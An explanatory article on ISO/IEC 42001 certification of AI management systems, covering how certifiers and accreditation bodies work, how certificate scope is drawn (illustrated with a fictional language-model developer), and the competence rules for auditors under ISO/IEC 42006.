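# Certification of AI management systems: auditor competence and scope boundaries

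## How management system certification works

In management system certification, an independent body audits how an organisation runs some part of its work and issues a certificate if the organisation meets a published standard. A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records that an organisation uses to set and meet objectives. Companies have long held such certificates for quality, environmental management and information security. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published ISO/IEC 42001, which extended the practice to artificial intelligence.

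The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not a particular model or product. ISO (2025) defines an AI management system (AIMS) as the interacting elements of an organisation that establish policies and objectives for providing, developing or using AI, along with the processes for achieving those objectives. An auditor who visits a company with a chatbot therefore asks who approves a new release, how the company assesses harm to users, and whether staff followed that procedure last time. The auditor may look at test results as evidence that testing took place and that somebody acted on it, but does not grade the chatbot.

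The limits of certification are easy to forget when well-known companies hold the certificates. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. It also notes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias.

According to ISO's general standard for certifiers (2015), certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and works in practice. The organisation sets that policy and those objectives itself. ISO/IEC 42001 constrains how it does so, but two companies with very different appetites for risk can both qualify. Dhiman (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU's AI Act in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*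 and reached a similar view, that the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves it to context, contract or law to define which risks are high or unacceptable.

Product certification falls under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A product certifier can use an AIMS certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice, but the product still needs its own assessment.

### Three kinds of audit

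Audits are classified by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, also called an internal audit, an organisation examines itself. ISO/IEC 42001 requires every client to do this regularly. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier. For example, a bank might send its own staff to audit the vendor of a credit-scoring model before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines the organisation. Management system certification always requires a third-party audit.

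Independent audits carry the most credibility because the auditor has no stake in the outcome, according to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI has an interest in that view, since its accreditation board charges certifiers for its services. The client also chooses and pays the certification body, and a strict certifier can lose business to a more lenient one, so rules and outside checks have to secure the auditor's independence. A customer's own audit has an advantage over certification because the customer can ask about the exact system it is buying and read everything its own staff found, whereas a certificate holder usually shows outsiders only the certificate.

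### The chain of checks

An organisation that wants a certificate, called the client, hires a certification body, which audits the client and decides whether to issue the certificate. An accreditation body checks whether the certification body is competent and impartial. Many countries have a single national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and DAkkS in Germany. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does this work. Its assessors examine a certification body's procedures and watch auditors during real audits, a practice called witnessing.

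Accreditation bodies use a multilateral recognition arrangement to gain some assurance about one another. Without that assurance, a certificate from a British-accredited certifier would have little value in Japan. Peers evaluate each accreditation body that wants to sign, and the signatories then accept one another's accreditations as equivalent. UKAS describes the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026).

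The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run this arrangement since 1 January 2026, when it took over the work of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt with certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which dealt mainly with laboratories and inspection. It adopted the short name Global ACI in April. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026) describes a body with accreditation organisations and stakeholders from 142 countries. It has three technical committees, the third of which covers certification, and an Arrangements Committee that looks after the single recognition arrangement that replaced the two earlier ones. Older rules and certificates still refer to the IAF and its arrangement, the MLA. DAkkS became a full member and signatory of Global ACI only in September 2026, as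 Global ACI (2026) announced.

ISO writes standards but is not part of this chain. It does not inspect companies or award certificates, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is wrong. Its committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, writes the rules that certifiers follow, and ISO lists Global ACI among the outside organisations with access to CASCO's documents.

### What each standard is for

Five standards come up repeatedly in this field, and each addresses a different party.

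| Standard | Whom it addresses | What it covers | Current edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The client | Requirements for an AI management system | 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certification bodies for any management system | Competence, consistency and impartiality; the steps from application to certificate | 2015 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification bodies for AI management systems | Additions to ISO/IEC 17021-1, including AI competence and audit time | 2025 |
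| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | How to assess and accredit certifiers, laboratories and others | 2017 |
| ISO 19011 | Anyone who audits a management system | Guidance, with no binding requirements | 2026 |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the base standard for management system certification. Before its first version in 2006, certifiers worked from separate guides for quality and environmental management, so expectations of auditors varied between sectors and regions, according to ANSI. The current edition applies to every kind of management system, though a certifier can specialise in a few. In mid-2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the 2015 edition as current and showed no new one. ISO last confirmed that edition in 2020 and has since closed another periodic review, which can lead to a revision.

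A certifier of AI management systems has to meet both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. According to ISO (2025), the second standard is needed because auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation handles data quality, ethics and AI risk. Its additional requirements follow the clause numbering of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and cover conflicts of interest and the competence of audit teams. Its annexes set out how to calculate audit time and what a certificate can look like.

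The fourth edition of ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, came out in May 2026 and replaced the 2018 edition. It gives more advice on remote auditing and "virtual locations", which matters for AI companies whose staff and computing work are spread over many places. It is mainly for first-party and second-party auditors. Certification auditors may draw on it, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 still sets the binding rules for certification.

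### Inside ISO/IEC 42001

The first three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 cover preliminaries such as definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and follow a template that ISO also uses for its quality and information security standards. A company with an information security certificate will recognise most of the headings and can often run the two management systems as one.

Clause 4 requires the organisation to determine its context: its role as a developer, provider or user of AI, the people with an interest in what it does, and the boundaries of its management system. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Under clause 6, the organisation plans how to assess and treat AI risks, and how to conduct AI system impact assessments, which examine what a system could do to individuals, groups and society. Clause 7 covers support, including resources,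 competent staff and controlled documents. Under clause 8, which covers operation, the organisation carries out the planned assessments and keeps the results. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and a management review, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct any problems these find. Managers know this sequence as Plan-Do-Check-Act.

Annex A supports the clauses with a catalogue of controls, which are measures that an organisation adopts to reduce risk. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives. They cover AI policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and dealings with suppliers and customers. Annex B explains how to implement the controls. Annex C lists sources of AI risk, such as a model whose performance drifts as its inputs change, and Annex D discusses use in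 different sectors.

An organisation must meet the requirements in the clauses, such as the clause 9 requirement for internal audits, but it can exclude Annex A controls if it justifies doing so. It first identifies its risks and decides which measures it needs. It then compares those measures with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked anything necessary. Finally, it records the result in a statement of applicability (SoA), which lists the controls it applies, the controls it leaves out, and the reasons. A firm that only uses AI from suppliers might exclude controls on model development. An organisation may also add measures that Annex A does not contain.

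The statement of applicability (SoA) contains much information that the certificate does not, because two certified companies can correctly apply different sets of controls. The auditor can also use it to test whether the company's risk assessment supports its reasons for leaving controls out, and whether the controls it claims to apply are actually in place.

In ISO's drafting convention, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A nonconformity is a failure to meet a specific requirement, so an auditor cannot record disappointing practice as one unless it breaches a "shall" or a commitment that the organisation has made within its own system.

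### The three-year cycle

A certificate is usually valid for three years, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the schedule of audits within that period. The company first submits an application describing its activities and sites. The certification body reviews it, agrees with the company on what the certificate will cover, calculates the time needed for the audit and appoints a team with suitable knowledge.

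The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors examine the design of the management system and the company's readiness. They read the policy, the risk assessment and the SoA, and check that the company has planned and begun its internal audits and management reviews. If the company has written its procedures but never used them, the auditors will normally tell it that it is not ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they test whether the system works in practice. They interview staff, follow individual AI systems through the records and compare what people did with the procedures.

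When auditors find a nonconformity, they grade it as major or minor, and the client must analyse the cause and respond. The audit team then makes a recommendation, but people at the certification body who took no part in the audit make the decision. This separation is meant to keep a team from approving its own work.

After issuing a certificate, the certification body conducts a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between full audits. The first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. Each surveillance audit covers only part of the system, along with internal audits, complaints, changes and progress on earlier nonconformities. In the third year, before the certificate expires, the certification body conducts a recertification audit of the whole system, and a new cycle starts.

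For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024 for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. It completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. On the usual schedule, it would have another surveillance audit in 2026 and recertification in 2027. The lack of findings is a good result but a limited one, because it covers only what the auditors sampled, and a surveillance audit is smaller than the initial certification audit.

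A client may need a special audit outside the regular schedule if it wants to add a service or if the certification body receives a serious complaint about it. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or narrow its scope, and the client can appeal against a decision. A new model release does not end a certificate. A developer that ships a model every few months will release several between visits, and the scheme relies on a sound process to handle each of them. Auditors check the records afterwards to see whether it did.

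### How certification for AI developed

ISO and IEC published the requirements for clients in December 2023, when there were no AI-specific rules for certifiers. ANAB nevertheless granted the first US accreditation in September 2024, to the audit firm Schellman. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes the process, largely in the words of the firm's chief executive, Avani Desai. Over about eight months, ANAB watched Schellman audit Evisort, which sells contract management software, and StackAware, which advises on AI risk. ANAB commented during the audits and afterwards visited Schellman's office to inspect the firm's own policies and procedures.

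It was the first time for ANAB too, and the two sides argued over how much of a client's technology an auditor must see. The process at first required companies to make their algorithms transparent. Schellman objected that few would reveal such proprietary information, and ANAB eventually agreed. Schellman, the firm under assessment, therefore helped to soften the test, though Desai presents the change as practitioners correcting an unworkable rule, and it does fit a scheme that certifies processes. Both sides still had to work out how to account for bias and hallucination (false output stated as fact) without access to the algorithms.

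ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, ten months after Schellman's accreditation. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*, its programme page for certifiers, now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for applicants, along with ISO/IEC 42001, ANAB's general requirements for management system certifiers and its Accreditation Rule 59. CEPA reports that UKAS accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) in January 2026, making it the first certification body accredited under the UK scheme.

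ISO's yearly survey of certificates first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards it covers on 31 December 2025. About 2.95 million of these are for the quality, environmental, and health and safety standards. AI management systems therefore account for at most about a tenth of the total, and probably far less, because the remaining 330,000 or so also include certificates for the much older information security standard. The survey counts only certificates from certifiers whose accreditation body has signed the Global ACI arrangement. It also contains no AI certificates from the UK scheme, because UKAS granted its first accreditation for the AI standard just after the survey's cut-off date.

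## Deciding what the certificate covers

An organisation can seek a certificate for all or part of its AI work. The certification body has to agree with the client on what the certificate will cover before it can choose auditors or quote a price. Both sides call this "scope", but they use the word for three different boundaries.

The scope of the management system is everything the organisation runs under its AI policy, risk assessments and related procedures. The scope of certification is the activities, products, services and sites that the certificate covers. The scope of an audit is what one team examines on one occasion, such as two departments and their records for the past year. The client decides the scope of its system and proposes a scope of certification. The certification body reviews that proposal, and later sets the scope of each audit after discussing it with the client.

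People confuse the scope of a management system with the scope of its certificate because the two often coincide, according to the ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group's *Âmbito e aplicabilidade* (2020), guidance on scope for auditors of quality management. The scopes differ when an organisation certifies less than it manages. A caterer might run every canteen under one quality system and certify only the canteens at certain customers' premises, which is acceptable if the certificate lists those premises. A single audit can cover less than the certificate, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets a certifier audit different sites separately, provided that the audits together match the scope on the certificate.

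### What the client may propose

Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) requires an organisation to determine the "boundaries and applicability" of its AI management system. It must consider its circumstances, such as its contracts and the laws that apply to it, and the requirements of people with an interest in its work. It must also put the scope in writing.

The clause sets no minimum scope, so a company does not have to include every AI system it runs. The clause also does not mention interfaces with work outside the boundary. Two definitions give the client more freedom. If the management system covers only part of a larger company, "organization" means only that part, and "top management" means the people who direct it. A company that certifies one division can therefore have the head of that division approve the AI policy, and the auditors may never need to interview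 the chief executive.

Advisers sometimes describe clause 4.3 as stricter than it is. The consultancy Elevate Consult, for example, says the standard requires organisations to map system boundaries across the whole life cycle, from inception to retirement. This is good practice, but the clause does not require it. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, from the audit firm Sensiba, describes a less demanding process in which an organisation identifies its roles and then chooses the AI systems to cover, which may include tools from other companies and systems still in development.

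### What the certifier must check

The limits on the client's choice are mostly in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers. India's accreditation body, the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), reproduces that standard's clauses beside those of ISO/IEC 17021-1 in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist that certifiers fill in when they apply for accreditation. Readers can use it to follow the checks in order.

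In its application, the client states the scope it wants and any outsourced work that affects whether it meets the standard. The certification body must resolve any difference in understanding with the client before it goes further. If it declines the application, it must explain why.

The main test is in clause 9.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42006, under which the certification body must ensure that the client's scope "includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". The certifier therefore has to ask what the chosen AI system depends on, and an accurate description of the scope the client has chosen is not enough.

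Clause 9.2.1.3 adds two checks at the edge of the scope. The client's risk assessment and risk treatment must extend to the boundary of the certified activities. The client must also address interfaces and include them in its risk assessment. Interfaces are the points where certified work relies on services or activities that are not entirely inside the scope. The clause gives the example of an organisation that shares computer systems, databases or telecommunications with others, or outsources a business function. At the end of its work, the audit team must conclude in its report whether the scope was appropriate.

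A certifier can reject a scope but cannot design one for the client. ISO/IEC 42006 permits a visit before the audit if its only purpose is to determine the scope and the client's readiness. Company-specific advice would count as consultancy, which the certifier may not sell to a client it certifies. A certifier can tell a client that its proposed scope omits a significant process, but the client has to work out how to bring that process under control.

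ISO/IEC 42006 also requires at least one statement of applicability (SoA) for every scope of certification, and its clause 9.1.3 ends with the sentence "The SoA defines the scope of certification." Taken literally, this is odd because an SoA lists controls, whereas ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certificate to identify activities, products and services at each site. The two rules are compatible if the description on the certificate identifies the work and the SoA identifies the controls that apply to it. The certifier must state the SoA's version on the certificate, so an outsider who wants the complete scope needs both documents.

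### How the client's roles change the scope

Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 groups the roles that a client must identify. AI producers include the people who design, develop, test and operate systems. AI providers offer platforms, products or services. AI customers include users. Partners include firms that supply data or integrate systems for others. One organisation can hold several roles, and its roles affect which requirements and controls apply and to what extent.

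A software firm that buys access to a language model and builds it into a recruitment tool is a customer of the model's developer and a provider to employers. It has good reason to leave out controls on training a model, but a company that sells the same tool and trained the model itself does not.

The scope can easily shrink unnoticed when an organisation declares its roles. If a developer describes itself only as a provider, much of the standard's material on development will look irrelevant, and the developer can plausibly justify leaving out those controls. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to identify the client's roles in the audit programme, so the auditors should compare the declared roles with the work the staff do.

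### Leaving out a control and leaving out an activity

A company can reduce its obligations by omitting a control from its Statement of Applicability (SoA) or by placing an activity outside the scope. Omitting a control is the smaller step because the activity it would apply to stays in the management system, so the company must still assess that activity's risks and include it in internal audits. The company might justify the omission in the SoA by stating that its risk assessment shows no need for the control and that no law or contract requires it. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company omit a control for one AI system and keep it for the others.

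Suppose a company omits a control on giving information to outside users, on the grounds that only employees use its internal coding assistant. An auditor can test this claim by asking for the list of accounts. If the list includes contractors, that reason does not hold.

If the company instead places the coding assistant outside the scope, the management system requires no risk assessment, impact assessment or internal audit of the assistant in its own right, so the auditor has much less evidence to examine. Clause 4.3 requires the company to document its scope but not to give a written reason for each activity it leaves out. The only real obstacle to the exclusion is the certifier's check for significant processes and interfaces, which depends on the certifier finding out that the assistant exists and what it does.

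### One developer, two scopes

Norwick, a fictional developer, has 150 people in AI roles. It trains a language model, sells businesses access to it through an application programming interface (API), and runs a consumer chatbot on the same model. Its staff also use the company's unreleased models, mainly to write code and filter training data. Training, the API and the chatbot all run on the same computers, which Norwick rents from a cloud supplier.

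Norwick could propose a scope for the whole company: "development and provision of language models, including training, the business API and the consumer chatbot, and internal use of released and unreleased models". It could also propose one for the business service alone: "provision of language models to business customers through an API".

| Activity | Whole-company scope | Business-service scope |
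|---|---|---|
| Training | Inside | Depends on whether the certifier treats training as a significant process |
| Shared infrastructure | Norwick's administration of the rented computers is inside; the supplier's data centres are an interface | The supplier is an interface, and so are Norwick's own teams that share the computers |
| Consumer chatbot | Inside | Outside, except where it can affect the business service |
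| Internal use of unreleased models | Inside, with Norwick as both producer and user | Outside, unless the models help to build or run the business service |

When the certificate covers the whole company, auditors can follow a model from data selection through testing to release. They can ask who may use an unreleased model, what it can reach on the company network, and who decided that this was safe. It is less certain how severe a risk that safety assessment must consider, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation adopt a view of risk suited to its context.

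The cloud supplier's operations remain outside the scope in both cases, because Norwick does not run them. Norwick still has to assess the effects of an outage or break-in at the supplier, and show how it manages the contract. A supplier's certificate does not replace this work. AWS's *New compliance guide available* states that customers remain responsible for defining their own scope, implementing controls and demonstrating conformity in the audit.

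The business-service scope adds interfaces within Norwick. A research engineer with administrator rights could accidentally replace the model behind the API. A surge of chatbot users could slow the service that businesses pay for. Norwick must include both possibilities in its risk assessment even though the certificate doesn't cover research or the chatbot. It may need controls such as separate access rights and reserved capacity.

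Whether the scope should cover internal use is harder to decide. An unreleased model that staff use only to draft marketing copy has little to do with the API. But Norwick's unreleased models write code, including some that runs the API, and filter data for the next model the API will deliver. A certifier should at least treat those uses as interfaces. The research team's other experiments with the same models could stay outside the scope, so a correctly drawn scope might largely exclude Norwick's most capable model.

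### Whether training can stay outside

Norwick's business customers buy a model's behaviour, which training largely determines. In its ordinary sense, the phrase "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system" includes training. BSI's *Establishing Clear AI Governance and Accountability*, a sales leaflet from a certifier, also includes models, datasets and pipelines in the scope.

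Suppose an employer complains that the API ranks job applicants with foreign names below equally qualified applicants. Norwick can add a filter quickly, but it also has to look for the cause, which may lie in the training data or in the ratings that people gave the model's answers during training. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the relevant part of the management system. If training is outside the scope, the auditors cannot trace the problem into it. They can read the research team's explanation, but they have no basis for testing whether that team followed a sound procedure.

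Norwick has a serious counterargument, which is that its business division could treat the research team as a supplier. The software firm with the recruitment tool can obtain a certificate without seeing how its supplier trained the model. It writes requirements into the contract, tests what it receives and records the remaining risks. Norwick's business division could similarly set acceptance tests, demand documentation of the data and refuse any model that fell short. ISO/IEC 42001 lets part of a company count as the organisation, and the rule on interfaces in ISO/IEC 42006 implies that some certified services will rely on activities outside the scope.

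The comparison has an important weakness because Norwick's management has full authority over the training of its own model, while the software firm has no authority over its supplier's training. The software firm can also change suppliers. Norwick's business division exists to sell Norwick's model, so it may be unable in practice to use its formal power to refuse that model.

Practice in quality management also favours inclusion. The ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group tells auditors not to accept that design requirements are inapplicable merely because a client has contracted out the design work. In another of its examples, a shelf manufacturer pays another firm to coat the shelves with metal. The manufacturer cannot advertise itself as a coating company, but it must include the coating in its management system and show how it controls the work. A company has even less reason to disregard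 a process that its own employees perform. This is an argument by analogy, since the guidance concerns another standard, and the group describes its papers as neither definitive nor a source of requirements.

The better reading is that Norwick has to include the training of any model it sells through the API but can leave out training runs for research models that never reach the service. But Clause 9.1.3 does not mention training or define "significant", so two competent certifiers could disagree. A certifier that accepts training as an interface should ask for evidence that the business division can reject a model in practice, ideally a case in which it did. It should also keep the word "development" off the certificate. The auditing group applies the same rule to a fashion company that designs and sells clothes but has factories make them. "Design and marketing" is accurate for that company,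 and adding "manufacture" would mislead.

Norwick may want to exclude training only because the training data and methods are secret. ISO/IEC 42006 provides another way to handle secrecy. Before the audit, the client reports which information it cannot show, such as source code or raw data, and the certifier decides whether it can audit the system adequately without it. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. Training can therefore stay in scope even if the auditors see some records only on Norwick's premises, or not at all.

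Including training can also delay a certificate. The auditing group advises against listing design on a certificate unless the client has verifiable evidence that it follows an established design process. By the same logic, a developer that has not trained a model since writing its training procedures has no such evidence for training. Norwick would need to complete a training run under the new procedures, or at least enough of one for the auditors to examine.

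### The case for and against a narrow scope

A narrow scope is often a reasonable start. Norwick would have fewer people to train in new procedures and fewer records to put in order, and the certifier would usually need fewer audit days. The auditors could also examine one service closely instead of spreading their attention over the whole company. Business customers might not mind, since the API is what they buy.

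The quality guidance allows such narrow scopes. Its examples include a hospital that certifies its emergency department, a manufacturer that certifies one product line, and a large organisation that applies its management system to some products or sites first and adds others over time. However, the auditor must check that the excluded work does not harm the organisation's ability to meet the standard, and that the certificate accurately describes what it covers. A client that later wants to add an activity applies for an extension, and the certifier can often do the extra work during a surveillance audit.

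ISO/IEC 17021-1 provides a procedure for extending a certificate but does not oblige a client to use it, which weakens the argument that a narrow certificate is a first step. A client tends to know which part of its business is in the best order, and can certify only that part indefinitely while its riskier work continues outside the certificate.

For a company like Norwick, a narrow scope may also save less than it appears to. Each team that stays outside the scope but shares computers, code or staff with the business service creates another interface for Norwick to assess and the auditors to check. In a company of this size, the same engineer may work on the API and an unreleased model on the same day. The definition of top management is also a problem, because the head of the business division would answer for the management system, but the chief executive probably decides whether to release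 a model early or delay it for more testing.

If a client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements in one part of the scope, the certifier must later remove that part. If Norwick held a whole-company certificate and ran the chatbot badly, the certifier could remove the chatbot and leave the rest certified. It could not sensibly remove training, because the remaining services depend on it. Suspending the whole certificate would make more sense.

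Scopes also go out of date. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a contract under which the client tells the certifier without delay about changes to the scope of its operations. The quality guidance gives the examples of a shop that begins to sell online and a construction company that takes on a design contract. Norwick might make a similar change by letting the model operate software on a customer's computers through the existing API. The product would keep its name and the certificate might need no new wording, but the old risk assessment would no longer cover the whole service.

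A narrow scope is easiest to defend when its boundary follows a real separation in the work. Norwick could separate the API from the chatbot with some effort, since they have different users and can have different staff. If it separated the API from the training of its model, the certifier would assess the service without examining the training that gives it its main properties.

### Exclusions under other standards

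The older management system standards have the same problem and limit exclusions in different ways. ISO 9001, the quality management standard, has the test most closely tied to the product. Its 2015 edition requires the scope to state the types of products and services covered. An organisation can treat a requirement as inapplicable only if it justifies doing so and the omission does not affect its ability or responsibility to ensure that its products and services conform. Joana dos Guimarães Sá, who helps lead the auditing group, told Richman in an interview for auditors that the 2015 wording brought the scope of the system closer to what certification needs. If ISO/IEC 42001 contained the same test, Norwick would find it very hard to exclude training, because training affects whether the API does what Norwick promises.

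ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, mainly limits what an organisation can leave out within its chosen scope. The final draft of its 2026 edition, ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), requires an organisation setting its scope to consider its authority and ability to control or influence its products and services over their life cycle. The organisation must then include every activity, product and service within that scope, and it cannot claim conformity if it excludes any requirement of the standard. It must also make the scope available to interested parties, whereas clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires only that the scope exist as documented information. Under ISO 14001, a manufacturer could still certify one of its five sites, but it could not leave out that site's paint shop, and its neighbours could find out which site it had chosen.

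ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is the standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. It applies the same rule on exclusions, with compulsory clauses and an SoA for the controls. Its scope clause also requires organisations to consider interfaces and dependencies with activities that others perform. For AI management systems, that point appears only in the rules for certifiers. Many companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification will already hold an information security certificate, and BSI warns them that the certificate's scope does not automatically extend to AI. They need a separate scope statement, because a list of protected information assets does not show which AI systems the company governs or in what role. Norwick's security certificate, for example, might cover the computers that store its training data but not how that data was chosen.

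The best-documented pattern of scopes drawn too narrowly comes from quality management. In *Design in ISO 9001 Scopes* (2021), the British accreditation body UKAS told certifiers that organisations had often taken "design" to mean only product design. They had claimed exclusions on that basis, although in many instances they also designed processes and services, and so that work was not audited. UKAS advised certifiers to consider the design of processes and services as well as products when reviewing a client's boundaries. It also considered organisations less likely than before to do no design at all.

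The word "development" could cause the same trouble in AI. Norwick's business division might say that it develops nothing because the research team trains the model. But the division may write the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, adjust the filters on its answers and choose which outside tools it can use, all of which change how the service behaves for customers. An auditor who accepts the label "provider" without asking who does this work would miss development inside the certified service, even if everyone had agreed to exclude training from the scope.

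## Choosing auditors who can judge AI work

After agreeing on the scope, the certification body has to find auditors who can judge the work inside it. At Norwick, for example, the auditors would have to recognise that a division calling itself a provider is also a developer. Clause 7 of ISO/IEC 42006, which NABCB reproduces in its checklist for certifiers, sets out the rules on auditor competence.

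ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets a certifier set its own criteria for each job, from reviewing applications to deciding on certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 adds minimum requirements. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the catalogue page for the British edition, links these requirements to AI management certification being a new market.

### Education, work and audit experience

Under clause 7.2.2.2, every auditor needs:

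- professional education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that included AI management system audits and audit management
- at least ten audit days, or three audits with both stages, within the past five years
- current knowledge of AI systems and auditing, kept up through further training and audits

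Trainee auditors gain their audit experience under the supervision of a more experienced colleague. This experience must include at least one initial certification or recertification audit and at least one surveillance audit. Trainees have to review documents and risk assessments, check how the client puts them into practice, and take part in the reporting.

These criteria can admit people who know little about AI. The qualifying audits may concern quality or information security, and the clause does not define work "related to AI systems" or specify whether the required year of such work can fall within the four years. A data protection officer could plausibly qualify after four years in the job, including one spent reviewing chatbot contracts, plus three days of training and ten days of auditing quality systems. The criteria would also exclude an engineer whose only work experience was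 three years of testing language models.

Information security certification has moved away from fixed minimums for auditors' experience. *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, from the Irish accreditation body INAB, lists the removal of a similar four-year rule among the changes to the standard for certifiers in that field. The IAF gave certifiers until 31 March 2026 to adopt the new edition. *Question 49.1 ISO/IEC 27006-1 vs ISO/IEC 27006* (2025), from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, responds to a question about whether six months or a year of experience would now be enough. It answers that no limit applies and that certifiers must decide for themselves what their auditors need to meet the knowledge requirements.

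ISO/IEC 42006 introduced a four-year experience rule about a year after the information security standard had dropped one. The difference is reasonable while few certifiers know enough about AI audits to set their own threshold, and a fixed number is easy for an accreditation body to check. But the rule only measures time spent in a field, so certifiers still have to find out what an auditor learned there.

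### What every auditor must know and what the team can share

Clause 7.1.3 divides knowledge between individual auditors and the team as a whole.

| Subject | Every auditor | The team between them |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | ISO/IEC 42001 and the documents that an AI management system contains | All the Annex A controls and how organisations implement them |
| AI | Basic concepts, the life cycle of an AI system, and how organisations assign responsibility for AI | Algorithms, machine learning and the methods of data science |
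| Risk and harm | Risks in the client's business sector | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias |
| The client's work | The sector's terms, technologies and practices | Software development, codes of conduct for trustworthy AI, and the effects of company structure and outsourcing |
| Auditing | Audit principles, and how to monitor and evaluate an AI management system | How to trace signs of serious incidents back to the relevant part of the system |

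The team must also know the legal obligations that apply to AI, though the clause does not make clear whether each member must. Every auditor must be able to apply their knowledge of AI in an audit, but team members can share the technical knowledge of the particular activity.

The team needs several of these kinds of knowledge to trace an incident. Suppose Norwick's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine and a user falls ill. The auditors would look for the user's complaint and find out who decided how serious it was. They would then check whether the impact assessment covered medical questions, which pre-release tests did, and who approved the results.

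According to a note in clause 7.1.2, one person may not have all the necessary competences, so a certifier typically appoints a team that has them collectively. This works only if a member with the relevant competence attends each interview. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the team leader to consider competence when assigning work. But if two auditors hold parallel interviews to save time, the one who understands data quality may be discussing training records with the personnel department while the other asks the engineers how they filter data.

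### Defining the technical area

The certifier must also define the knowledge that a team needs for the client's technical areas. A technical area can be a field of AI (such as computer vision or natural language processing), an application (such as fraud detection or healthcare), or a combination of the two. The standard gives examples but no complete list, so each certifier can define the areas' boundaries itself.

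Broad areas make it easier to find auditors, but if a certifier treats natural language processing as one area, someone who once built a spam filter could count as competent to audit Norwick. Defining the area by application doesn't help much, because Norwick's customers use the same model to screen job applicants, write software and summarise medical notes. A more useful definition would be "development and provision of general-purpose language models". The certifier could add automated programming, since Norwick's unreleased models write some of the company's code.

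The people who choose auditors may know less about AI than the auditors they appoint. Clause 7 requires the staff who review applications and select teams to know ISO/IEC 42001, the relevant law, basic AI concepts and the client's sector in general terms, but not algorithms, data quality, bias or impact assessment. They could read Norwick's application without realising that one model filters the training data for the next, and so not look for an auditor who understands the risks.

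ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives some protection by requiring the certifier to have access to technical advice in every area where it works. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to confirm that the stage 2 team is competent after stage 1, when the auditors have read the client's documents and should have a better idea of what they need to know. However, the stage 1 team leader may carry out this check, and a leader who overlooked a gap in stage 1 could easily overlook it again.

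### Technical experts

A certifier can fill gaps in a team with a technical expert, who knows the subject but works under an auditor's direction. It selects experts based on the team's needs and the audit's scope. The certifier and the client agree on the expert's role in advance, and an auditor must accompany the expert during the audit. The expert can advise the team on preparation, planning or the audit itself, but may not act as an auditor.

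This restriction makes sense because an auditor has to connect each finding to a specific requirement, support it with evidence and discuss it with the client without suggesting a solution. An AI researcher might instead judge Norwick against the best laboratory she knows, or tell its engineers how to fix a test.

The arrangement is weaker when the auditors cannot follow the expert's advice. Suppose the expert says that Norwick's bias test compared too few job applicants to find the difference it was meant to detect. The lead auditor has to decide whether this breaches a requirement and, if so, which one. If she does not understand the statistical point, she may drop it when Norwick's engineers object, or copy it into the report and be unable to defend it.

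ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits outsourcing, so a certifier cannot hand the technical part of the audit to an AI testing company. But it can contract individually with one of that company's employees as an auditor or expert. That person must sign an agreement on confidentiality and impartiality and disclose any past or present relationship with the client.

### Team leaders and the transition rule

A team leader must meet all the criteria for auditors and have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, including scoping, planning, document review, examination of the risk assessment and formal reporting. The leader must have gained this experience under the supervision of an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

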